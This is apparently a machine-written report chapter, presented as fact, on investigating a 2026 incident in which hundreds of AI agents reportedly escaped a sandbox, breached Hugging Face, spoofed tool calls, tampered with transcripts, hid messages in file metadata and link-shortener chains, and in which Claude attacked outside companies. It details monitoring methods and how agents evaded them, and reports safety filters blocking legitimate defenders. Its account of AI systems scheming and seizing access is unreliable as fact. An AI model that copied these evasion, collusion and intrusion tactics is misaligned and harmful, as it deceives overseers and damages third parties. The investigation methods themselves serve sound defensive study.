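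Investigators should choose a backup model in advance, because the response to an incident may make their first choice unavailable. When AISI cut off internal access to its most capable models, an investigator who had planned to use one of them would have needed another.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials referenced in it left the company.

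Hugging Face did not say which models had refused. Refusals like these were partly a matter of policy. Many commercial models run alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. According to The Stack, Anthropic said in June that it had deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were likely harmless. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) adds that the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity capabilities a condition of releasing US models.

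Anthropic ran three versions of its classifiers on its own incident transcripts, and all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript. When the classifiers scored only the agent's actions, each flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns. Anthropic presents this as evidence that its filters would have stopped the attacks, but the filters would probably also stop an outside investigator who asked Claude to analyse the transcripts.

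A filter may also switch the investigation to a different model instead of stopping it. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* says that Claude Fable 5 reportedly passes cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. Investigators who missed the switch would attribute the analysis to the wrong model, so they should record which model answered each request whenever the service provides that information.

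Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that this took hours instead of days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical account, which says that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the agents' encrypted code. Decryption is a good task for an untrusted model because a person can rerun it and check whether it produces the same working commands.

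Deciding which activity had done real damage and which was a decoy required more judgement. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes records full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, but it meant nobody had to rely on a model or a tired person to tell real rootkits from imitations on those machines.

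The company was also lucky that its investigator model did not have the same weights as the attacking agents. When it chose GLM-5.2, it did not know which model the attacking agents were running on, and it thought an unrestricted open-weight model was one possibility. While the attacker's model is unknown, it is safer to have two investigator models from different developers ready.

After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, which gives selected defenders fuller use of its models. Lee doubts that such arrangements are enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He co-wrote the post-mortem he is recommending there, but the advice is sound, because an approval that takes two days is not much use during a four-day attack.

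Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further, telling Fortune in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that commercial American models are dangerous to rely on in a cyberattack. His company makes money by hosting open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though the refusals were real. Open-weight models might not remain available either, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

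A company can test its fallback model before an incident. It could give the model the records of an old break-in, including the malicious code, and ask it to decode the commands and list the credentials involved. This would show whether the model refuses, whether its answers are right, and whether the company's hardware can run it fast enough.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had trouble with the same kind of filter at OpenAI, the cybersecurity classifiers, until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR calls this access crucial to its work. OpenAI also supplied a "rail-free" version of the model for some of the analysis.

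Sol, an untrusted model, worked on nearly every task in the first table. It searched the transcripts, extracted events, wrote summaries and chose anecdotes for people to read, often by directing large groups of sub-agents. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra sorted messages by project. The human reviewers wrote the report, but Sol had picked out most of the transcript passages they read.

The malicious change labelled "temporary network diagnostics" shows how this could go wrong. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the suspect's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another Sol agent to review the episode, and it gave a worse assessment, suggesting that the first might have *overstated* the problem. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the change, and that for all the suspect knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.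 This is a poor excuse, because agents who were taking part in the misconduct could not authorise it. METR saw no sign that either Sol agent was lying.

METR could not rule out that Sol deliberately deceived it, but this matters more for some findings than others. Sol reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, including copies of itself, which a model trying to protect the suspects would have had little reason to report. Sol also found no agent planning to manipulate its chain of thought and no subtle or large-scale spoofing, but it would have reported the same if it had been hiding something. These negative findings may well be right, but they depend much more on Sol's honesty and skill. The damaging findings are not fully reliable either, because METR also suspects that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

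METR's choice of model drew criticism on the forum LessWrong. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought the method might be fine for now but "would fail catastrophically" with models that really were scheming together. Others asked whether the reviewers could have used Claude, an open-weight model or an older OpenAI model, which METR's report does not settle. Greenblatt, who had helped define untrusted models three years earlier, did most of the transcript analysis himself. He jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

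Sol was a reasonable choice for searching the records, because the reviewers had six days and Sol was capable and available, with free credits and very high usage limits. But OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would have given METR a second model to read the transcripts without sending them elsewhere. The second model would have been most useful for rereading the negative findings and the episodes where Sol had judged how deceptive an agent was, and it would not have needed to reread everything.

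### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first search had picked out. Confidentiality was a strong reason to do this in-house, because the incident transcripts included data from the companies that Claude had attacked. But using Claude meant that a person would see an incident only if Claude flagged it first.

The review found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. But that result is statistically compatible with a model that catches only 40 per cent of incidents, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The finding that there were no other incidents as serious depends on Claude in the same way METR's negative findings depend on Sol.

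Anthropic also used models as graders in its experiments, for example to decide whether an answer acknowledged real-world harm. Its researchers designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but there were too many results to check them all. They have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. If a grader catches 60 per cent of cases, true rates of 20 and 40 per cent will appear as 12 and 24. Both figures are too low, but the second is still twice the first.

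Comparing two conditions works only if the grader makes the same mistakes in both. Anthropic's offline monitor did not, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to overlook actions that it flagged when the reasoning was removed. A comparison is therefore least reliable when the experiment adds or removes text that could sway the grader's judgment. In those cases, a grader from another developer would be a useful check, especially one that sees only the actions.

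Using Claude for a first pass over millions of transcripts was sensible. Anthropic's later assessment of its models was harsher than its first. The obvious next step is to have another developer's model review a share of the transcripts that Claude cleared. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, which should be enough time to arrange this.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

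Computer security has an older version of this problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. The compiler has source code too, which an earlier copy of the compiler has usually translated.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. A second alteration makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker can then delete both from the source. Anyone who inspects the source will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still contain the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create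 yourself."

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of translating its own source code. The test then has three steps:

1. Use an unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler, whose binary code will look different but which should behave as the source specifies.
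2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, both binaries come from the same source by way of compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly, and any difference needs explaining. The unrelated compiler can have flaws or even malicious code, as long as nothing in it would tamper with this particular source in the same way. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

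Investigators can borrow two ideas from this. First, they can learn little about the tendencies training has put into a model's weights by reading its instructions, just as Thompson's victims could learn nothing about the binary by reading clean source code. Second, another model can be useful even if nobody trusts it. An open-weight model may have faults of its own, but it could still expose a cover-up by GPT-5.6 Sol, as long as it had no tendency to hide the same things.

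The comparison fails at the third step. Two honest models will describe the same transcript in different words, and one model may describe it differently on two occasions because its word choice is usually partly random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change the output. There is also no source code from which to work out exactly what an honest model should have written. Two models that agree may share a mistake, so their agreement isn't proof in the way that an exact match is for a compiler.

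Investigators can get closer to Wheeler's test by comparing short, structured answers instead of prose. They might ask each model for the entry number, the system affected, whether the instructions allowed the action, and a severity from 1 to 5. They should also run each model twice to see how much its answers vary. If two runs of Sol gave different severity ratings for 8 per cent of events, and Sol and GLM-5.2 differed on 11 per cent, most of the difference between the models could be chance. If Sol and GLM-5.2 differed on 30 per cent, and Sol's rating was nearly always the lower one, investigators would have good reason to read those events themselves.

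### Containing an untrusted investigator

An investigator model with tools works from files that contain a detailed record of a successful attack. METR's concern that reading about collusion might encourage Sol to collude is a reason to contain such a model as carefully as the suspects. Investigators should set up at least the following safeguards:

1. **Read-only copies.** The model writes its notes to a separate folder and cannot reach the original evidence or the stored hashes.
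2. **No working credentials.** Before the model sees a transcript, a program replaces each password and key with a label such as "credential 17". Using the same label every time lets the model follow a stolen credential from one agent to the next without being able to use it. Staff should still cancel the real credentials, because the program may miss some.
3. **No contact with suspect agents.** The model runs on a separate network and shares no storage, message board or package service with them. OpenAI's agents communicated through the service that supplied their software, so an investigator that installed an ordinary Python package from the same place could have read their messages and left replies. Staff should install whatever software it needs beforehand.
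4. **No hidden contact between investigators.** If the model directs sub-agents, their instructions and reports pass through a channel that records everything. Two models that are supposed to check each other should not see each other's notes.
5. **Preserved logs.** A separate system records the investigator's prompts, chain of thought, tool calls and discarded drafts. The investigator cannot edit these records, and staff keep them for as long as the evidence itself.

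The fifth safeguard matters most if someone later finds that the model was unreliable. With full logs, investigators can identify every finding the model handled and redo only those. Discarded drafts may be particularly useful, because a model that found a serious event and then left it out of its report probably mentioned it earlier in its work.

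## Searching the transcripts and building the timeline

Even with suitable models, investigators can't afford to study every transcript closely. METR spent its $400,000 of credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or a little over $300 each. At that price, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would have cost about $2.8 billion. Most of them were probably much shorter than METR's, but even at a hundredth of the price they would have cost $28 million. Investigators therefore search in stages, starting with cheap methods on all the transcripts and using expensive ones only on those that remain.

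### A search in stages

The search starts with a written definition of the harm, which determines what counts as a find. Anthropic's four incidents all fit the description "Claude gained unauthorised access to a real outside system". That description would exclude an agent that scanned 9,000 strangers' machines but failed to break into any, even though the owners might well want to know about the scan. METR used a broader definition when it counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, including agents that only did something clearly in aid of the attack, such as looking online for exposed credentials.

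Investigators then search every transcript with simple rules, usually text patterns such as one that matches any web address. A model reads the flagged transcripts and applies the written definition, and people read the ones it escalates.

Suppose 200 of a million transcripts contain the harm. The rules flag 95 per cent of those 200 and 2 per cent of the harmless transcripts. Of the transcripts it receives, the model escalates 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

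| | Harmful transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 200 | 999,800 |
| After the rules | 190 | 19,996 |
| After the model | 171 | 200 |

The two stages together find 171 of the 200 harmful transcripts, or 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90). The recall rates multiply because the model never receives the ten transcripts that the rules dropped. Adding a stage can save work, but it cannot recover transcripts dropped earlier. If the people at the end recognise 95 per cent of the harmful transcripts they read, they find about 162, and recall falls to about 81 per cent.

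In return, people read 371 transcripts instead of a million. Without the rules, the model would find 180 harmful transcripts, nine more than with them, but it would have to read about fifty times as much, and people would receive nearly 10,000 false alarms instead of 200.

It is usually better to add more rules. If a transcript goes forward whenever any rule matches, each extra rule can raise the recall of that stage but not lower it, though the model will have more to read.

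### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs was an agentic search, in which a model gets a question and search tools, then chooses which files to open and what to look for next. This method is fast, but the model may not open every relevant file.

It made sense to do the quick search first, even though it missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and a slower, more thorough search would have left them unaware for longer.

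The second search followed the staged design. Its 481 million transcripts included the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. Including these logs was a good decision, because the main agent's transcript may show only the task it delegated and the summary it got back. The first scan looked for public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) to Claude. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, though there could still be milder ones.

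A scan like the first one takes very little work. Addresses on private networks fall within a few reserved ranges, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, so a program can ignore addresses in those ranges and flag all others.

The second stage was harder because the incidents were so rare. If Claude had wrongly escalated only one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have received about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven runs they were looking for. Reading the false alarms at ten minutes each would have taken one person about nine months. A search on this scale needs a very low false alarm rate, and investigators may be tempted to get it by telling the model to escalate less, which lowers recall.

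Filtering for signs of internet access was reasonable given what Anthropic wanted to know, because an agent that spends ten hours or more attacking strangers over the internet will almost certainly print a public address at some point. But the filter left about 472 million transcripts that no model read, which could contain several kinds of harm.

The clearest case is harm inside the laboratory. The message board in the OpenAI case was on an internal package server, so an agent could read it, post to it and falsify its own tool calls without contacting any public address. An agent could also steal secrets from the laboratory's own systems without contacting one.

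An agent may also reach the internet through an intermediary. OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to fetch outside pages for them, and a command sent to an internal server may contain only that server's name. The agents also split up and encrypted much of the code they used against Hugging Face, and a search for web addresses will miss any that are encrypted. A program the agent leaves running in the background may contact outside systems without printing anything in the transcript.

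Separate rules could cover some of these cases. They might flag commands that write to a service shared by many agents, long strings of encoded text, and any attempt to open a log file or a password store. Records from the network gateway would help with the background programs.

### METR's twelve sweeps

METR started with transcripts that OpenAI had collected using a text pattern for mentions of the message board. All of them were relevant in some way, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the whole collection once for each kind of behaviour METR wanted to find. METR calls each pass a classifier sweep. It developed eight sweeps during its second visit and added four during its third.

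The transcripts were too long to fit in Sol's context window, the text a model can take in at once, so Sol read them one window at a time. For each window, Sol listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in each, gave it a subcategory where one applied, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 with a reason. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report for the human reviewers.

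The twelve sweeps looked for:

- attacks on Hugging Face, and on other organisations as a step towards it
- communication outside the main board, and attempts to delete or change messages
- large joint projects, team structures, and help given to other agents for no clear benefit
- deception of humans, evasion of security checks, tampering with transcripts, and manipulation of the chain of thought
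- attempts to warn humans

Overlapping questions are useful because one sweep can catch what another misses, as METR found. An earlier sweep for deception did not pick up the spoofed tool calls. METR discovered them during follow-up work, wrote a sweep specifically for tampering, and ended up with 96 transcripts. Even that sweep missed the spoofing by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had founded the message board. Similarly, the sweep for deleted messages found that agents were leaving messages in the "property" fields of stored files, which the sweep for other channels of communication missed.

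METR thinks most of the missed spoofing was hard for Sol to follow because it was complex and happened in background programs. Reading in windows may have made this worse. If an agent starts a background program in one window and the false output appears three windows later, no single window shows both. Investigators could reduce this problem by overlapping the windows and carrying forward a short list of facts, such as which programs are still running and which credentials the agent holds.

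Some sweeps had the opposite problem and flagged too much. The sweep for agents that considered warning humans produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. None of those agents warned anybody. People can check ten hits in an afternoon, so a low threshold for flagging does little harm when the behaviour is this rare.

Human review was the bottleneck, and METR did not have time to read much of the final sweeps' analysis of joint projects, team structures or evasion of security checks. For an investigator with two days on site, three or four sweeps read properly may be more useful than twelve.

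The time also depended on the rate limit, which is the number of tokens that OpenAI's service would process for METR each minute. The limit was 40 million on the first visit and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one sweep meant reading 6.5 billion tokens. Twelve sweeps would have taken more than 32 hours at the lower limit and just over three hours at the higher one. Outside investigators should therefore agree on the rate limit and the budget before they arrive.

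The $400,000 was good value. One person would have needed at least 65,000 hours to do the reading, so the cost was at most about $6 for each of those hours.

### Sorting the message board

METR relied more on rules for the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries beginning with "zz". Around 87 per cent were fragments of files, because entries had a length limit and agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR used patterns to find numbered fragments, then ran a program that put them in order and tried to decode the result. The program recovered 4,489 complete files and found clear signs of another 1,366 that were incomplete or damaged.

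Other patterns sorted ordinary messages by their opening words. For example, a message starting with "zzASK" counted as a question. Patterns worked less well for behaviour with no standard wording. A set of patterns for "trip-wire" reports, which agents' programs sent after the agents had finished, matched 351 entries, but METR expects that most of these were not trip-wire reports.

The opening words also don't show which project a message belongs to. To find out, METR had Sol pick the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each context window, and note what they meant. GPT-5.6 Terra then sorted these messages into 56 kinds of work. Terra could not reliably tell attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two groups.

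This method produced about 110,000 apparent messages, although the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. Some of the excess was duplicates, but METR thinks more of it came from messages that agents wrote but failed to post, for example because they were too long.

### From events to a timeline

To build a timeline from events found on different machines, investigators first convert every timestamp to one time zone, normally UTC. Willison's post on *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th" July, but Thursday was the 9th. Time zones may explain the error, because the first action that Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on the 9th, when it was still Wednesday the 8th in California.

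METR estimated times by spacing entries evenly between moments when an agent had seen a clock. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160, each entry gets half a minute, which puts entry 120 at 14:10. But if one command just after entry 100 took 20 minutes, entry 120 actually happened at about 14:23. METR tested its estimates on about 139,000 known times, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. Known times tend to come in clusters, though, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. A timeline should mark estimated times as estimates and give a range where two events are so close that their order is uncertain.

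Investigators next need to work out which events belong to the same agent. They can keep a table that links each run's identifier to the names, keys, credentials and network addresses it used, but none of these is enough alone to identify an agent. The names 36861 and ARVO36861B in METR's report share a number, which could mean one agent or two that had the same task. Credentials can also be shared. The agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July immediately posted them on the board, where any reader could use them.

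Hugging Face had even less information. Its technical account describes a single "agent", but METR later counted about 700. The agents ran the attack from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, so hundreds of agents would have looked much like one to Hugging Face.

Investigators also need to cite a log entry, by file and entry number, for every statement in the timeline, rather than rely on a model's summary. METR describes an agent called KAM1196A that agreed to sacrifice its own chance of success by taking down its target program. The reviewers added this story after leaving OpenAI's premises, and their analysis agent's notes did not make clear whether KAM1196A took the program down. If they had recorded the entry number of KAM1196A's last relevant action, they could have asked OpenAI to check.

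Finally, the timeline should show gaps as entries of their own. Here is part of one for the Hugging Face attack:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Record | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered | Attack logs | Earlier actions may be missing |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent called 38148c finds Hugging Face credentials | Transcript | The time is an estimate |
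| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c gets a Hugging Face server to reveal its files | Transcript | The time is an estimate |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent called JAN183411 runs code on a Hugging Face worker | Transcript | Hugging Face's logs may give the exact time |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many transcripts end | Transcripts | The agents may have kept running |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | Attack logs | Later actions may be missing |

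It also helps to record when each organisation learned of an event. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until four days later, but without a separate column for what it knew, a reader could easily assume that it already suspected them when it made contact.

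### Hugging Face's reconstruction

The most detailed public timeline is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Grouping makes a record like this readable. For example, thirty failed attempts to use the same password on the same server can be one line in the timeline, as long as the original entries remain available.

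Most of the evidence came from the Modal customer's sandbox, where Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the attack. After decrypting what it could, the company translated the records into the commands the agents had run and compared them with logs from its own systems. Because it recovered only some of the logs, the agents probably took more actions than it found.

The replay that Hugging Face published alongside the timeline gives the exact total as 17,613 and divides the attack into nine phases. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same number:

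| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents found a way into Hugging Face's servers, according to METR's timeline. But the replay lists "initial access" and a "foothold" on 9 July. The two accounts are compatible if these terms refer to the Modal customer's sandbox, where the replay begins. Anyone merging timelines from two organisations has to check what each means by words like "access".

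The two sources could also help settle whether the agents stopped early on 12 July or kept running after their transcripts ended. Hugging Face recorded 3,892 actions that day, about half as many as the day before. If the hourly count fell sharply at 01:30, the agents probably stopped. If it stayed about the same for hours afterward, many transcripts are missing their endings.

### Separating real effects from decoys

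In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credits its analysis agents with separating genuine impact from decoy activity but does not explain how they did it. Comparing the sandbox logs with logs from Hugging Face's own systems was probably the most important part, because the agents under investigation had administrator control of the sandbox and could have written anything in its logs.

Investigators can apply the same comparison to each action:

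| Attacker's log | Victim's log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Command and apparent success | Matching change or access | A real effect |
| Command and error message | Matching refusal | A failed attempt |
| Command and apparent success | Nothing, though the log was working | A decoy, a simulation or an action against some other system |
| Command and apparent success | The log has a gap | Unknown |
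| Nothing | Unexplained change or access | A missing record or another intruder |

Some commands look alarming but are harmless by design. Fortune (2026) gives the example of "DryRun=True", which tells a system to simulate an action without carrying it out. A model that searches for dangerous commands could easily report one as a successful attack. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, so the total is a better measure of how hard the agents tried than of how much damage they did.

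The confirmed effects were far fewer, though some were serious. The agents got into Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. They also read customer records, which were operational data about search queries.

More records turned up later. HiddenLayer, a security company, based *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. In September eight researchers found a much larger collection, which they describe in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had stored their code in a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link, so the researchers could follow the chains and reassemble the scripts. They decoded more than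 80,000 scripts, some encrypted with keys stored in other chains.

Hugging Face told the researchers that it knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. It also said the scripts duplicated ones it already had. The duplication is reassuring about the company's timeline, but the missed list raises some doubt about how thoroughly it searched for evidence left on other people's services.

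The 80,000 scripts can't be counted as 80,000 further actions, because agents may have stored a script several times or never run it. Swarm traces reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and tried to delete evidence. For claims like these, the scripts are good evidence of what the agents intended, but Hugging Face would need its own logs and Slack's to establish which searches and deletions succeeded.

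## Checking the investigator's findings

Models made most of the judgements behind the 2026 timelines, such as whether a log entry belonged to the attack, whether a message was about tampering, or whether a transcript contained anything of interest. If a model reports something that did not happen, investigators can find the mistake by looking up the entry, but when it misses something, no finding points them to it, so they can only estimate how much they have not seen.

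### How accurate models are as investigators

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on operating-system logs from 36 staged attacks and 15 harmless sessions. One task was to decide whether an alert was real. On the scenarios from a large public dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log as attacks, and GPT-5 flagged 12. The models had more trouble finding lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to the next. The best model caught 7 of 19 cases.

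*HIDBench* (2026) shows that reading only what a model flags can give too favourable a view of its performance. Claude Opus 4.6 searched three sets of intrusion logs. In one set, 86 per cent of what it flagged was malicious, but the overall match between its flags and the truth scored only 0.283, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When malicious items are rare, this score is roughly the square root of the product of precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items that are flagged). The model must therefore have found only about 9 per cent of the malicious items. The same calculation gives a recall of about 52 per cent on another set and 96 per cent on the third.

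Models also tend to investigate problems that have already been pointed out. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disc copies from ten computers that had been through complete attacks, along with a security product's alerts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 per cent for detection and planned repairs combined, and no model dealt with every problem on any one computer. The models reliably followed up the alerts but often failed to look for problems that had not triggered one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a harder test by Chona and colleagues, where leading models did badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. METR saw something similar when it asked an agent to search its transcripts for anything interesting. The agent found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims did not hold up when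 checked.

Accuracy is lower still when a model has to find the exact step at which a run went wrong. Much of the research uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The model has to name the earliest mistake that decided the outcome and the agent that made it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original step accuracies were 25.5 per cent on the automatically generated runs and 8.8 per cent on the hand-crafted ones. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0 and 29.1 per cent respectively. It named the right agent much more often, in 68 and 73 per cent of runs respectively.

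*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy also tends to fall as runs get longer. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives the model less to read by starting from the final result and working backwards through the steps that contributed to it. It beat the most accurate rival in each test by only two or three percentage points, but used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens. The tests included runs averaging 156 steps, and Mythos 5's PyPI run was about twelve times as long.

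Part of the problem is that many failures may have no single decisive step, as some researchers argue. *Structural Baselines* also warns that a method can score well just by guessing the positions in a run where the labelled mistakes usually occur. Investigators should therefore trust a model more to identify the responsible agent than the step where things went wrong, and a person should read any passage that the report presents as a turning point. Newer models have overtaken most of those tested here, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how often a current model fails.

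### Confirming every citation

The cheapest check needs no model. If every finding cites its log entries, a program can go through the whole list and confirm that:

- the file exists and still matches its stored hash
- the quoted words appear in the cited entry, apart from differences in spacing
- they come from the part of the entry that the finding says they do, whether that is the reasoning, the command or the output
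- the agent, model and time match the run's own details
- each total equals the number of entries cited for it.

Investigators can catch findings that report a plan as an action by checking which part of the entry a quotation came from. One agent in the OpenAI case wrote in its reasoning that it "could delete current message files". That is evidence that the agent considered deleting the files, but investigators would need a command and its effect to show that it deleted them.

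A program can't tell whether the investigator has interpreted a passage correctly. For example, the agents often described themselves as "poisoned". Someone who read the word in a quotation might report sabotage, but METR worked out from the context that it meant an agent had already seen its calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

Models also cite sources they have no way of knowing. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. With each action, the agent had listed the inputs it was relying on by labels such as "in-3", and a separate table matched each label to a document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna read 64 cases and had to say which earlier records contained a particular value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited.

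In 28 cases, the researchers withheld the table needed to answer the question about citations, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers happened to be right. Luna named one in 21 cases and was right in 12. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table.

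An investigator has no answer key, so Sonnet's 22 correct guesses and four wrong ones would look equally convincing in a report. Investigators should therefore save any table that links an agent's labels to its documents, and use a program to look the labels up. They should also allow the model to answer "cannot tell" and count how often it does, since a model that never does is probably guessing some of the time.

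### Planting known cases

The program checks only what the investigator reported. To measure what the investigator misses, the people running the investigation can hide a known number of cases among the records and count how many the investigator finds.

Investigators can make test cases by inserting harmful activity from confirmed cases into harmless transcripts, with the names, addresses and passwords changed. Some of the harm should come late in the run. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it attacked the real company, so a search that loses track of long runs could miss an incident like that. Planting harmless activity that looks alarming also lets investigators measure false alarms. The planted material belongs in a marked working copy, never in the original evidence, and investigators have to remove it before they publish any totals.

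If the investigator finds 27 of 30 planted cases, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 73 to 98 per cent. The breakdown by type of case may be more useful than the total. If the investigator found all ten stolen passwords, all ten attacks on outside systems and seven of ten falsified tool calls, the next round of work should focus on falsified tool calls. Anyone who changes the investigator's instructions then needs new planted cases to test it, because the old ones will now overstate its recall.

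Planted cases also have to look real. A model that recognises a test may search more carefully than usual, and a dishonest model could report every planted case while hiding the genuine ones. Investigators can mix the planted cases with ordinary transcripts and ask a model not involved in the search to pick out the planted ones. If it does much better than chance, the planted cases need to be more realistic.

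Anthropic's four known incidents served as an accidental test of its second search, but 30 planted cases would have tested it much better. If a search finds all 30, investigators can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of such cases. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95 per cent, they would need it to find all of 59 planted cases.

However, investigators can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of. For example, nobody had reason to plant a spoofed tool call before the early deception sweep, because METR did not yet know that agents had made one.

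METR could have planted test cases when it wrote its sweep for transcript tampering. The sweep missed spoofing by PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board. This agent had left a program running in the background that watched for a trigger word. It then entered a command that should have printed REALBEFORE and, after a short pause, REALAFTER. The transcript shows an extra word at the start of the output, INJECTED10841, followed by the agent's comment, "It works!" GPT-5.6 Sol did not flag this, although the evidence was in plain text.

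A simple program might have done better on cases like this. The agent used the command "echo", which prints the words that follow it, so the correct output is usually known in advance. A program could search all 1,300 transcripts and flag every simple echo command whose output differed from what it should have printed. It would miss more sophisticated spoofing, but many of the agents' tests were simple echo commands.

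### Reading a random sample

Planted cases are artificial, so people also need to check some of the model's verdicts on real cases. They should read random samples of both the items it flagged and the items it did not, without seeing the verdicts first. Anthropic's researchers read outputs that their graders had flagged, which is a good way to find false alarms but cannot reveal cases the graders missed. METR sampled from both groups when it tested the text patterns that sorted messages on the board.

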